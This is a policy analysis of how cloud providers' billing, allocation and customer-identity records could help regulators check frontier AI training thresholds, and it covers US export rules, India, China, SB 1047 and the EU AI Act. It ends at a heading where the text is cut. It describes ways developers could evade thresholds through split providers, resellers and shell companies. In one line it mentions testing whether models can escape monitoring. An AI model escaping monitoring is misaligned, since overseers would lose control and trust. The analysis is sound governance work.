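In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) think unnecessary inspections are a small burden compared with missing a dangerous run, because few companies can afford frontier training. But their method would flag any customer whose hardware is fast enough to complete a frontier run in three to four years. For a run of 10²⁶ operations, that takes only about 800 to 1,100 H100 chips at their 16-bit peak. At $2.50 per chip-hour, 1,000 H100s cost $1.8 million a month, which many companies outside frontier AI can afford. The inspections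 would therefore reach well beyond the few companies that can afford frontier training, unless the regulator raised the cut-off.

### Work spread over several providers

Each provider's records cover only its own services, so Microsoft could not review anything the Israeli ministry did on other companies' services. Suppose a developer trains one model across three providers and performs 4 × 10²⁵ operations with each. The total is 1.2 × 10²⁶, but each provider's records would accurately show fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

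Developers have ordinary reasons to rent from several providers. Anthropic rents from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX because it needs more chips than any one of them will supply. So a regulator should expect partial records even when nobody is hiding anything. A missing provider always makes the customer's total too low. One of the most useful things billing data can show is that a customer used too little computing to be a concern, but a regulator can conclude this only if it knows about all of the customer's providers.

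Seferis and Fist use the term "compute structuring" for splitting or altering work to avoid regulation, by analogy with splitting bank deposits to stay under a reporting limit. Until recently, the chips training one model had to exchange data constantly over very fast links, which discouraged this. Newer training methods need far less communication. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) concludes that they make it "significantly more feasible" to run parts of one job with different providers, and that this will be hard to detect unless the providers share information. It is uncertain how likely developers are to try it.

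Seferis and Fist are more optimistic. They would add up a customer's possible training jobs over every period, including jobs that ran one after another and jobs that ran at the same time while exchanging data. Splitting a job doesn't reduce the total computation, so it would still show up in the sum. Secret training might still be possible, but they aim to stretch a run that normally takes about 100 days to three years or more, by which time the model would be out of date. They admit that the method would fail if developers could train the parts of a frontier model almost independently.

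Seferis and Fist base their conclusion on hypothetical cases and did not test it on real customers' records. They assume that providers report large jobs to each other or to a central body, though they acknowledge that this happens only partially. They also assume that providers know who their customers are. They count names, billing addresses, card details and IP addresses as enough for this, but a provider can hold all of these without knowing who owns the company renting the compute.

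*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* also concludes that audits of customers' total use would probably need a platform for sharing information between providers. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, suggest that providers share information only about customers approaching a threshold. Two providers could use private set intersection, a cryptographic technique, to find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. Heim and Egan also suggest that the US government collect figures every six months on how much computing power is rented below the threshold in each region. A sudden rise could be an early sign that customers are splitting their use, although regional totals would not identify them.

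### Resellers and shell companies

Resellers can make the records overstate or understate how much compute a single developer uses. If a reseller rents 40,000 chips and divides them among 400 small businesses, the provider sees one customer large enough to train a frontier model. If one developer rents from four resellers, the provider sees four medium-sized customers. In both cases the records have the correct chip-hours but list them under the reseller's name instead of the user's.

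The records can miss a large user that splits its computing between shell companies. Any method that totals use by customer, including Seferis and Fist's, will fail until somebody establishes that the companies have the same owner. A provider can look for payment details or devices that the companies share, and a regulator can require resellers to identify their own customers. Very large rentals are also harder to hide because they cost tens of millions of dollars, and investigators can try to trace that money even if the company names don't identify the owner.

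### Chips outside any provider's records

Roughly half of frontier compute capacity belongs to the developer's own corporate group, so no outside provider keeps records for it. Rahman and Tajdari consider a company that runs its own machines harder to monitor, in theory, than a cloud tenant, because it controls all the software on them. Their classifier would work on such machines only if the hardware prevented the owner from turning off the measurements or faking them.

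A developer with both rented and owned chips is also hard to assess. Even if its cloud provider can show that the developer performed at most 8 × 10²⁵ operations on rented chips, a regulator can't conclude that the total stayed below 10²⁶, because a modest cluster of the developer's own could have performed the rest.

The best way to fill this gap is with evidence from other sources. Large data centres are hard to hide, and their owners buy chips and electricity from other companies. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) examines how much analysts could learn from electricity data about much smaller sites. Even a site with the equivalent of 16 H100s draws about 20 times as much power as a typical household, so analysts can rule out residential meters. Among commercial and industrial customers, the data mainly reduces the number of sites inspectors would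 need to visit. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that governments could verify compliance with rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One such scheme would require them to install special verification hardware there, which goes far beyond collecting cloud companies' bills.

A US regulator may also have no practical way to obtain records from a foreign provider with no US business. Heim and Egan warned that strict US rules could drive customers to less regulated countries and encourage global cloud companies to shift business to foreign entities. They thought US rules could be effective alone for a while, given the size of the American cloud industry and US influence over the chip supply chain, but would need international cooperation in the longer term. Seferis and Fist saw the main obstacle to sharing reports as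 political, because the United States, the European Union and China would have to coordinate.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* discusses a broader objection from a critic named Mueller, that AI computing is simply distributed computing and governing it would require unrealistic control over the world's computers. If training continues to spread across sites, large runs could become much harder to detect physically within a decade. But spreading it out is still expensive. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates that the hardware to perform 10²⁶ operations across many small sites would cost about $3.8 billion, although the later stages of training are easier to spread than the first.

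### Training without a clear beginning or end

The distinction between training and inference works well for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Since late 2024, developers have put much more computing power into later stages, especially reinforcement learning, which mixes training with inference.

The mix of training and inference in a job depends on choices that the provider cannot see. Suppose a model writes eight equally long answers to each problem and trains on the best one. Training on an answer takes about three times as much computation as writing it, so inference accounts for 8 of every 11 operations, or 73%. If the model trains on all eight answers, inference accounts for 8 of every 32, or 25%. The two jobs might serve the same purpose, but a classifier could label the first as mostly inference and the second as mostly training.

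Compute accounting handles this better than classification because it counts both kinds of operations. A regulator could start from the total and ask the developer to explain how it divided the operations. The wording of the law determines whether operations spent on writing answers count towards a threshold.

The total is less helpful when a developer keeps a research cluster for years. Its staff start and stop experiments, return to earlier versions of a model and build several products on one pretrained model. The allocation log may show only that the same machines were busy throughout. Suppose a developer spends 7 × 10²⁵ operations on pretraining and then makes two upgrades of 2 × 10²⁵ each, the second building on the first. The final model takes 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations in total, but no single stage reaches 10²⁶. The provider's records don't show which stages belong together.

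Seferis and Fist add up a customer's compute use over every possible period, so they don't need to identify individual runs. This works for a customer whose use is usually low. But at 34% utilisation, a cluster of 100,000 H100s performs 10²⁶ operations in about 34 days. A frontier developer with a cluster that size would exceed the threshold in any period longer than about five weeks, so the regulator would learn nothing new from an alert.

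### Training compute and what a model can do

Accurate records of training compute would still mislead a regulator that treated the number of operations as a measure of danger. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. By comparison, xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶. Public estimates of the training compute for those Claude models had typically been too high.

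*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the figure for Claude includes reinforcement learning, citing a clarification from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. So Anthropic did not get below 10²⁶ by leaving out the later stages of training. A reply to the post points out that the word "most" allows that Anthropic's largest models may have used more.

McCandlish concludes that a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ operations can miss capable models if nothing else triggers the duty. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ for large developers, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. McCandlish expects this change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently.

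A lower threshold would also make the providers' task harder. At 34% utilisation, reaching 10²⁶ operations in 90 days takes about 38,000 H100s, but reaching 10²⁵ takes only about 3,800. Many more customers would pass the size filter, which would lead to more false alarms.

Kaplan's figures also show that a developer's total computing power reveals little about any one model. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had the equivalent of about 1.19 million H100s, by Epoch AI's middle estimate. Working together at 34% utilisation, these chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in under three days, or more than 120 times that number in a year. Most of the 2026 models used less than three days' worth of this capacity. If Anthropic's suppliers combined their bills, they could show that it had enough capacity to exceed the threshold many times over, but not whether any particular Claude model had exceeded it.

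The records are still relevant to AI progress. Kaplan attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms, which billing records don't show, but still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Developers need it to run the experiments that lead to more efficient training, and to serve the customers who pay for the research. A supplier's records may therefore be better evidence of how much research a developer can do than of how capable its next model will be.

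In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure for comparing developers' models. Perplexity measures how well a pretrained model predicts text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 8 does about as well as a guess among eight equally likely options for the next piece of text. Under the proposal, companies would adopt common limits based partly on perplexity, and each would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. A week later, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for agreed limits with safeguards at each step, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

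Perplexity has a clear advantage over a count of operations because it reflects improvements in pretraining efficiency. For this reason, a commentator from METR, which evaluates AI models, called it "directionally much better than just compute" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

Kaplan mainly objects that perplexity does not reflect reinforcement learning. Three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had almost identical pretraining results but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability tests, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game and warns that limiting it would push developers towards more reinforcement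 learning. He would instead combine tests of finished models' capabilities, tests of whether they can escape monitoring, and an assessment of how much AI contributes to developing new systems. Independent evaluators would have access to the companies' internal processes.

A cloud provider cannot supply any of these measurements from its ordinary records. To calculate perplexity, somebody needs access to the model to run it on a chosen set of texts. If lawmakers replaced compute thresholds with such measures, a regulator could still use a provider's records to check when a developer had the hardware to train a model, but the regulator would have to get the number that triggers the duty from the developer or an evaluator.

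## What must providers already record or report by law?

No US law requires cloud providers in general to verify who their customers are or to report large AI training runs. The closest US rules are export controls, which apply to chips outside the country and focus on customers with links to China. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a general rule requiring providers to identify foreign customers, but appears never to have adopted it. India and China have broader rules, which they wrote for cybersecurity and policing.

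| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Whom it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| US rule on exporting H200-class chips to China | In force since 15 January 2026 | Chip exporters, their buyers in China and the buyers' remote users |
| US rule on remote access to chips | In force since 19 November 2026 | Overseas data centres that serve companies from China and other listed countries |
| US customer identification proposal, January 2024 | Apparently never adopted | US cloud providers and their foreign customers |
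| US cluster reporting proposal, September 2024 | Apparently never adopted; the order behind it is revoked | Owners of very large clusters |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed the House in January 2026; apparently not enacted | Foreign users of controlled US chips |
| India's cybersecurity directions | In force since 2022 | Data centres, cloud companies and others |
| China's log and real-name rules | In force | Network operators and internet companies |
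| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Operators of very large clusters |

### Why export controls did not cover rented chips

Export controls restrict sending items abroad, and a company that rents out remote access to a computer does not send the computer anywhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs US export controls, concluded in January 2009 that supplying computing power through the cloud fell outside its regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014. Data centres could therefore give remote access to customers in countries to which shipping the same chips would have required a licence, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

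In guidance issued in May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that they already needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. This requirement clearly covers chips that a Chinese company buys for its own site in Singapore. It is less clear whether the older rules covered chips that a Singaporean company owned and rented to Chinese customers. The Bureau's newest rule takes a position on whether such past arrangements were legal, a position that Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls "contestable".

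Both 2026 rules get around the 2009 opinion by attaching conditions to the hardware. An exporter may now need a licence because of who will use the chips remotely, so someone has to identify those users.

### H200-class chips for China

The January rule made it easier to sell some chips to China. The Bureau had previously presumed that it would refuse licences for them, and it now decides case by case. The rule covers chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, provided that the exporter meets a list of conditions, which the Federal Register (2026) sets out in full. Three of them concern the people who will use the chips remotely:

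- The exporter must obtain a description of the buyer's know-your-customer procedures and give it to the Bureau. The procedures have to prevent remote access by military users, weapons programmes and parties on US restriction lists.
- The exporter must give the Bureau a list of the intended IaaS users that are in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or that have their headquarters or ultimate parent there.
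- If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must verify that neither the buyer nor its IaaS customers will pass on model weights trained on them to anyone the licence application did not disclose, unless the Bureau authorises it. They also must not give a prohibited party remote access to an algorithm trained on the chips.

This is an unusually direct demand for a cloud company's customer list, but the Bureau gets the information indirectly, from the buyer in China through the exporter, which might be Nvidia. The list also names intended users before the chips arrive, so it is a forecast. The rule sets no schedule for updating the list, although the Bureau could add one as a condition of a particular licence. The rule also doesn't require the list to state how many chips each user will have or for how long.

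The Bureau says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of the exporter's certifications. Chip specifications are fairly easy to confirm, because an independent laboratory in the United States has to test at least a sample from every shipment. Checking who logs in to a data centre in China is much harder, since US officials need the Chinese government's cooperation to inspect one. The Bureau expected the rule to bring in only about 100 more licence applications a year, so it could at least read the lists closely.

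### Overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies

The November rule deals with chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule is meant to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions, and that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it.

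According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), anyone who exports advanced chips, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that supplies a "significant" amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in Country Group D:5, a list of countries under US arms embargoes that includes China. The Bureau reviews applications case by case.

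**The threshold.** "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip power in US export controls:

TPP = peak trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

An H100 performs at most 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The 16-bit peak gives the same answer, so TPP does not depend on the number format. The threshold in H100s is then:

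12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

At $2.50 per chip-hour, 760 H100s cost about $1.4 million a month. A customer would need about 38,000 of them, fifty times as many, to perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at 34% utilisation. With 760, it would take more than 12 years. The rule therefore covers companies far from the frontier, which could fine-tune a large model or serve one to customers but could not train a leading one from scratch. It will also cover smaller clusters as chips improve. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 330 of them meet the threshold.

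TPP measures how fast hardware can compute, whereas a training compute threshold measures the total computation it has done. A customer with 700 H100s therefore stays below a TPP of 12,000,000 however long it keeps them. The provider's allocation log is the most useful record for checking compliance, because a monthly total of chip-hours could hide a short period in which the customer had several thousand chips.

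It also matters whether the operator has to add its customers' compute together. The introduction to the rule refers to supplying "an entity" in one place and "companies" in another. Suppose two unrelated Chinese firms each rent 500 H100s at the same site. Each has access to about 7,900,000 TPP, and together they have about 15,800,000. Morrison Foerster describe the threshold as applying to compute for "companies", while Wiley Rein describe it as applying to "an entity", so a cautious operator would use the combined figure.

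**Linked data centres.** According to Morrison Foerster, the rule counts data centres that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one site, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold simply by dividing a customer's chips between them. Three linked sites with 300 H100s each for Chinese customers would count as one site with 900, which is over the threshold. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power they supply to these customers from the rest.

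The rule seems to leave open a different way of splitting work. If a Chinese company rents 700 H100s from each of five unrelated operators whose sites are not linked, no operator's own records would show it crossing the threshold. To find that company, providers would have to share customer records with each other, as Heim and Egan, among others, have proposed.

**Ownership.** The Bureau of Industry and Security requires data centre operators to investigate their customers thoroughly and find out whether anyone in the listed countries controls them or owns any part of them, even through another company. This is the closest US law comes to requiring cloud companies to identify their customers' beneficial owners, whose identities are the biggest gap in the records these companies ordinarily keep. The duty to investigate is wider than the licence requirement. For example, an operator must look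 for a Chinese investor's 20% stake in a Singaporean customer, although that stake alone would not make the customer's ultimate parent Chinese.

An operator cannot escape the duty by avoiding questions. Under the export regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and the government can infer that awareness when a company deliberately ignores the facts.

Suppose a data centre in Malaysia rents 800 H100s to a start-up registered in Singapore. The operator's allocation log puts the chips at about 12.7 million TPP, so the start-up is large enough to matter. Its registration papers list a holding company in the British Virgin Islands as the sole shareholder. The operator asks who owns the holding company and learns that it belongs to a technology group in Shenzhen. The operator now knows that the ultimate parent is Chinese, so it needs a licence before it can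 supply the chips. If the start-up had refused to answer, a careful operator would have turned it away or offered it fewer chips.

The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose the products, videos or posts that each user of a shop or social network sees. The Bureau says these systems do not pose the same security threat. To rely on this exemption, an operator has to know what its customer is running, which a bill does not show.

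ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, builds both recommender systems and large language models, and either can involve training a neural network on thousands of chips. The 2026 classifiers that separate training from inference would not distinguish these two kinds of training. The MIT experiments distinguished types of network, but on servers with two chips each. An operator will probably ask the customer for a written statement and look for obvious contradictions.

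**Existing customers and later changes.** A data centre already serving these companies above the threshold has 90 days from the rule's effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. One that continues without a licence may "face future export restrictions". The rule also applies if a data centre buys chips for other customers and later begins supplying Chinese ones. Morrison Foerster note that whoever then holds the chips needs a licence, even if they had no part in the original sale. An operator therefore has to keep checking its customers, because a small one can grow past 760 chips or come under new ownership.

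US export rules often exempt foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts, but companies also cannot use that exemption for foreign-made servers.

**Monthly reports.** The second part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau sees a higher risk of chips being passed on to China. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) explains that deliveries to companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if someone files monthly reports. According to Morrison Foerster, this duty falls on the exporter, re-exporter or transferor. The US government should therefore receive regular information about the chips when Microsoft or Amazon expands a data centre in Malaysia. These reports would help it count the chips, but would not necessarily identify the customers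 who rent them.

**Chips inside the United States.** The licence requirement applies only when chips are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. A cloud company that buys chips in the United States and installs them in Texas does none of these, so the rule does not appear to cover customers who rent them, whether a Chinese company abroad or an American developer. US sanctions still forbid the cloud company to serve certain people and firms, but complying usually means screening names against a list. The new rule has the least effect on the largest American data centres, which are the most important ones for overseeing frontier developers.

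### The 2024 proposal to identify cloud customers

The January 2024 proposal would have applied to US providers wherever their machines were. It grew out of efforts to stop foreign hackers, who can rent a US server under a false name, use it for an attack and close the account before investigators trace it. In January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to make providers verify foreign customers' identities. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 extended the effort to large AI training runs in 2023.

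Under the proposal, each provider would have run a written customer identification programme. It would have asked every new customer for enough information to determine whether the customer or any of its beneficial owners was foreign. If so, it would have had to verify their identities, using documents or other evidence. The minimum information was:

- the customer's name and address
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number, bank account or cryptocurrency wallet
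- an email address and a telephone number
- the IP addresses used to open or administer the account, with the date and time of each use
- the beneficial owners, meaning anyone who owned at least 25% of the customer or had substantial control over it.

Providers' privacy notices show that they already held most of this information. The proposal would have added ownership, verification and a minimum retention period of two years after the customer closed the account or last used it. The retention period would have made the most difference for access records, because AWS and Azure keep customers' activity logs for 90 days by default. Under the proposal, providers would have kept the IP addresses and times of access for the life of the account and two years afterwards.

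The proposal also required providers to store the records securely and limit third parties' access to them. Providers would have kept the records themselves and described their customer identification programmes to the Commerce Department in an annual certification. US providers would have had to ensure that foreign resellers of their services had identification programmes too. This would have given US providers a reason to learn about customers they otherwise know only through a reseller's account.

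Providers would not have had to verify customers whose owners were all American. The Commerce Department could also have exempted a provider from checking foreign customers' identities if it ran an approved programme for detecting and deterring abuse of its services.

Limiting the rule to foreign customers would have made it much less useful for overseeing AI developers. A French start-up would have had to prove its identity to AWS, but even a perfectly run programme would have produced little new information about OpenAI or Anthropic, because both are American companies.

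#### Reports on training runs

The proposal would also have required a provider to notify the Commerce Department within 15 days of learning of a transaction with a foreign customer that resulted, or could result, in the training of a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The report would have named the customer and given the computing power used, the expected start and end dates, and the security measures protecting the model's weights.

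The proposal did not set a number of operations that would trigger a report. Tim Fist, who co-wrote *Governing Through the Cloud*, criticised this in Welch (2024), *Can BIS Control the Cloud?*, a newsletter analysis published two days later. The only figure he found in the technical definition was "at least tens of billions of parameters". Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a provider cannot count them without seeing the model. Fist argued that providers needed a definition they could apply before training began.

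Executive Order 14110 contained a temporary definition. It covered a model that needed more than 10²⁶ operations and was trained by the customer on a cluster in one data centre, with fast network links and a peak speed of 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster needs between about 50,000 and 101,000 H100s to reach that speed, depending on the number format. A customer could have trained a model past 10²⁶ operations within 90 days on 40,000 H100s, and the model would have fallen outside the definition because the cluster was too slow.

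Another clause asked for "the model of the primary AI used in the training run accelerators". This garbled wording could mean the type of chip or of AI model. Fist took it to mean the AI model and asked whether a French lab would want its American cloud supplier, often a direct competitor, to track what the lab was building. He suggested that hardware that hides a customer's code and data might let a provider confirm some facts about a training run without learning the rest.

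The Commerce Department could also have ordered providers to restrict a particular foreign customer, or all customers in a country, after a pattern of malicious cyber activity. Providers would have had up to 180 days to comply, and the restriction would have ended after a year unless the department extended it.

### Industry's objections

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (i2Coalition), a trade association for hosting and cloud companies, opposed the proposal. Industry critics raised concerns about its cost, its effectiveness, and its effects on privacy and competition.

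Cost is the strongest of these objections for a small hosting company, which may have thousands of foreign customers who each pay a few dollars a month. Checking one customer's identity documents could cost more than that customer's business is worth. The proposal also defined cloud infrastructure broadly enough to include services with no connection to AI. Defenders could answer that providers could choose checks that suited their risks and could seek an exemption, but a small company would still have needed staff or lawyers to design a programme and certify it every year.

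The privacy objection is that a provider would have had to collect more sensitive information and keep it for longer. Anyone who breached its systems could then have stolen identity documents and ownership details as well as email addresses. The security requirements and the limits on third-party access would have reduced this risk, though not as much as never collecting the documents.

Critics also expected foreign customers to move to foreign providers, as Heim and Egan had warned in 2023. When Fist discussed the power to restrict whole countries, he thought it might be better to keep the customers and be able to observe them if foreign cloud services could replace American ones. The same reasoning favors a fairly light identification rule over a ban, but only if the rule does not also drive customers away.

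One objection is that these checks would be ineffective, because honest customers would fill in the forms and criminals would use stolen identities. Fist agreed that this was a problem for AI too, since a customer with enough money for frontier training could also pay for false documents and shell companies. Banks face the same problem, and their checks still make it more expensive to hide. Investigators also have many more chances to find a secret AI developer than a hacker, because the developer needs to pay for thousands of chips for months, while the hacker needs one cheap server for a few days.

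Most of these objections are much weaker if a rule applies only to very large AI customers, as Egan and Heim had proposed. A provider might have a few dozen such customers, and it already negotiates with them in person. Fist pointed out that billing information alone would show which ones to look at, because a customer with 20,000 linked H100s is probably not running an ordinary website. The Commerce Department attached its AI reporting requirement to a duty to identify a far larger number of ordinary foreign customers, so the AI measure faced opposition to a rule that mostly wasn't about AI.

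### What happened to the US proposals

In January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the basis for the training-run reports. He did not revoke Executive Order 13984, which he had issued himself and which instructs the Commerce Department to write rules on customer identification. Nearly three years after its proposal, the department does not appear to have issued a final rule, and providers have no duty to follow the proposal until it does. The department could still adopt the identification requirements alone, but it would need another legal basis for the training-run reports.

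A second proposal, which the Bureau of Industry and Security made in September 2024, would have required quarterly reports from developers of very large models and from companies that owned or planned to acquire a computing cluster faster than 10²⁰ operations per second. Cloud companies would have had to report their own largest clusters. Unlike the customer identification rule, the proposal would have covered hardware that served American developers and hardware that companies such as Google or Meta used themselves. It also relied on Executive Order 14110, so it lost its legal basis in the same way, and the Bureau does not appear to have adopted it.

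The Commerce Department formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026, so the rule imposes no current duties on providers. Issued in the last days of the Biden administration, it would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, but the government never enforced it.

In mid-January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by a large majority, according to Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*. The bill would give the Commerce Department clearer authority to control remote access to chips, because the department would not have to find an export or a transfer first. The department could therefore regulate a foreign customer's use of chips that never left the United States. The Senate does not appear to have passed the bill. Even if it did, the Act would mainly grant a power, and the department would still have to decide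 which records providers must keep.

### India, China and California

India has one of the broadest record-keeping rules for cloud companies. In April 2022 its national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, directed data centres, cloud companies and providers of virtual private servers and networks to record verified information about every customer. This includes why the customer is hiring the service and who owns the customer. US providers do not routinely have to ask for either. The Indian rule also requires companies to keep the information for at least five years after the customer leaves.

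A separate direction requires providers and companies to keep logs of their computer systems for a rolling 180 days. They must give these logs to CERT-In when they report a security incident or when the agency orders them to. If an AI training run takes three months, logs from its start will still exist when it finishes, whereas the 90-day default on AWS and Azure is barely long enough. But 180 days is too short if a regulator first asks questions when the developer releases the model six months later.

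India's experience partly supports the warning that companies will leave. Several providers of virtual private networks (VPNs), including ExpressVPN and Surfshark, removed their physical servers from India in 2022 because of the customer-record rule. VPN companies are a special case, since many promise customers that they keep no records. The large cloud companies stayed. It would also be harder for an AI developer to move thousands of scarce chips than for a VPN company to move a few servers.

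Since 2017, China's Cybersecurity Law has required network operators to keep logs for at least six months and companies to verify users' real identities before providing services such as internet access or domain registration. The Counter-Terrorism Law also requires internet companies to check their customers' identities and refuse service to anyone who will not identify themselves. Chinese cloud companies therefore ask customers to register under their real names before renting them servers on the mainland. These rules help Chinese authorities trace a user or an incident. They would not help a foreign regulator, and they do not cover a Chinese developer that rents from an unrelated company overseas.

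SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models, would have been the most specific law of the three. The legislature passed it in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. One clause applied to operators of computing clusters with a peak speed of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. When a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to identify the customer, ask about its business purpose and assess whether it intended to train such a model. The operator would have had to repeat the assessment each time the customer used that much again, and be able to shut down the customer's resources promptly.

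This clause would have applied to customers of any nationality, including OpenAI and Anthropic when they rented a large enough cluster. The operator would have had to keep records of its checks for seven years and give them to the state's Attorney General on request. California's later law on frontier AI, SB 53, places duties on developers and has no equivalent for cluster operators.

The customer records in the three broadest schemes overlap only partly:

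| Record | US proposal, January 2024 | India, 2022 | SB 1047, vetoed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Means and source | Not listed | Means and source |
| IP addresses | Each access or administrative action, with times | Addresses assigned to the customer, and the one used at sign-up | Each access or administrative action, with times |
| Ownership | Beneficial owners | Ownership pattern | Not listed |
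| Purpose | Not listed, apart from AI training reports | Purpose of hiring the service | Business purpose and intention to train a covered model |
| Length of use | Expected dates of a reported training run | Period of hire | Not listed |
| Minimum retention | Two years after closure or last use | Five years after the customer leaves | Seven years for records of the operator's checks |

None of the three lists requires providers to routinely record how many accelerators each customer had, of what type and for how many hours, so a regulator would still depend on providers' billing records. The November 2026 export rule comes closer, because an operator must know which chips a customer can use to compare that customer with the 12,000,000 TPP threshold. But under the rule, operators have a reason to make this comparison only for customers with a possible connection to China or another listed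 country.

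## Which duties of frontier developers could the records help to check?

Laws on frontier AI impose duties on developers rather than on the companies that rent them chips. Depending on the law, a developer may have to notify a regulator of a large model, publish a safety plan, test its models, protect their weights and report incidents. A provider's records can help to check duties that depend on an amount of computing power, a date, a payment or a company's identity. They contain almost nothing about whether a developer tested its model properly or made it safe.

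### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has a much lower training compute threshold than the American laws. It presumes that a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks, poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or of learning that it will, but can argue that its model is an exception. The Act calls the developer the model's "provider", which here does not mean a cloud company.

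The count includes everything intended to improve the model before release, such as pretraining, fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 let a developer estimate the total in two ways. One multiplies the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and utilisation, as a provider would when working from its bills. The other works from the design of the model. In its simplest form, it is:

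operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Tokens are the pieces of text the model trains on. Each token takes about two operations per parameter in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold.

A cloud provider doesn't know the number of parameters or tokens, so its records are a useful check on this second method. H100s running at 34% of their peak 16-bit speed take about 7.4 million chip-hours to perform 9 × 10²⁴ operations. If the provider billed 12 million chip-hours during the training period, the Commission could ask what the other 4.6 million were for, though there might well be an innocent explanation. The guidelines also accept an error of up to 30%, so a developer could report 9 × 10²⁴ in good faith when the true figure was nearly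 1.2 × 10²⁵.

Notification dates are easier to check. The guidelines expect developers to estimate their training compute before the main pretraining run starts, so the duty to notify can arise before the cluster is switched on. A signed reservation for the hardware is then relevant evidence. A cluster of 60,000 H100s can reach 10²⁵ operations in under six days. If it began work on 1 March, the notification would be due by about 21 March at the latest. A developer that notified the Commission in June would appear to be late, although it might have spent the spring on small experiments. The allocation log could not rule that out, but telemetry might provide evidence against it.

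The records could also help identify companies that heavily modify someone else's model. Under the guidelines, such a company takes on a developer's duties if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the company cannot find out the original figure. About 1,300 H100s could perform that many operations in 90 days at 34% utilisation. Many companies rent clusters of that size, so a provider's records would give the Commission a list of possible modifiers but would not show which of them had modified a large model.

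Developers must also keep technical documentation that covers the computing power used, the training time and the energy consumed. A provider could compare all three with its own measurements, and its power readings may be better evidence of energy use than anything the developer has.

The Commission can demand documents and information from the developer, evaluate the model and, since August 2026, fine a developer that gives incomplete or misleading answers. The Act directs these powers at the developer, so the Commission would normally request Anthropic's Amazon invoices from Anthropic rather than from Amazon. A similar request to Google could cover its internal records of its own chips.

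### California and New York

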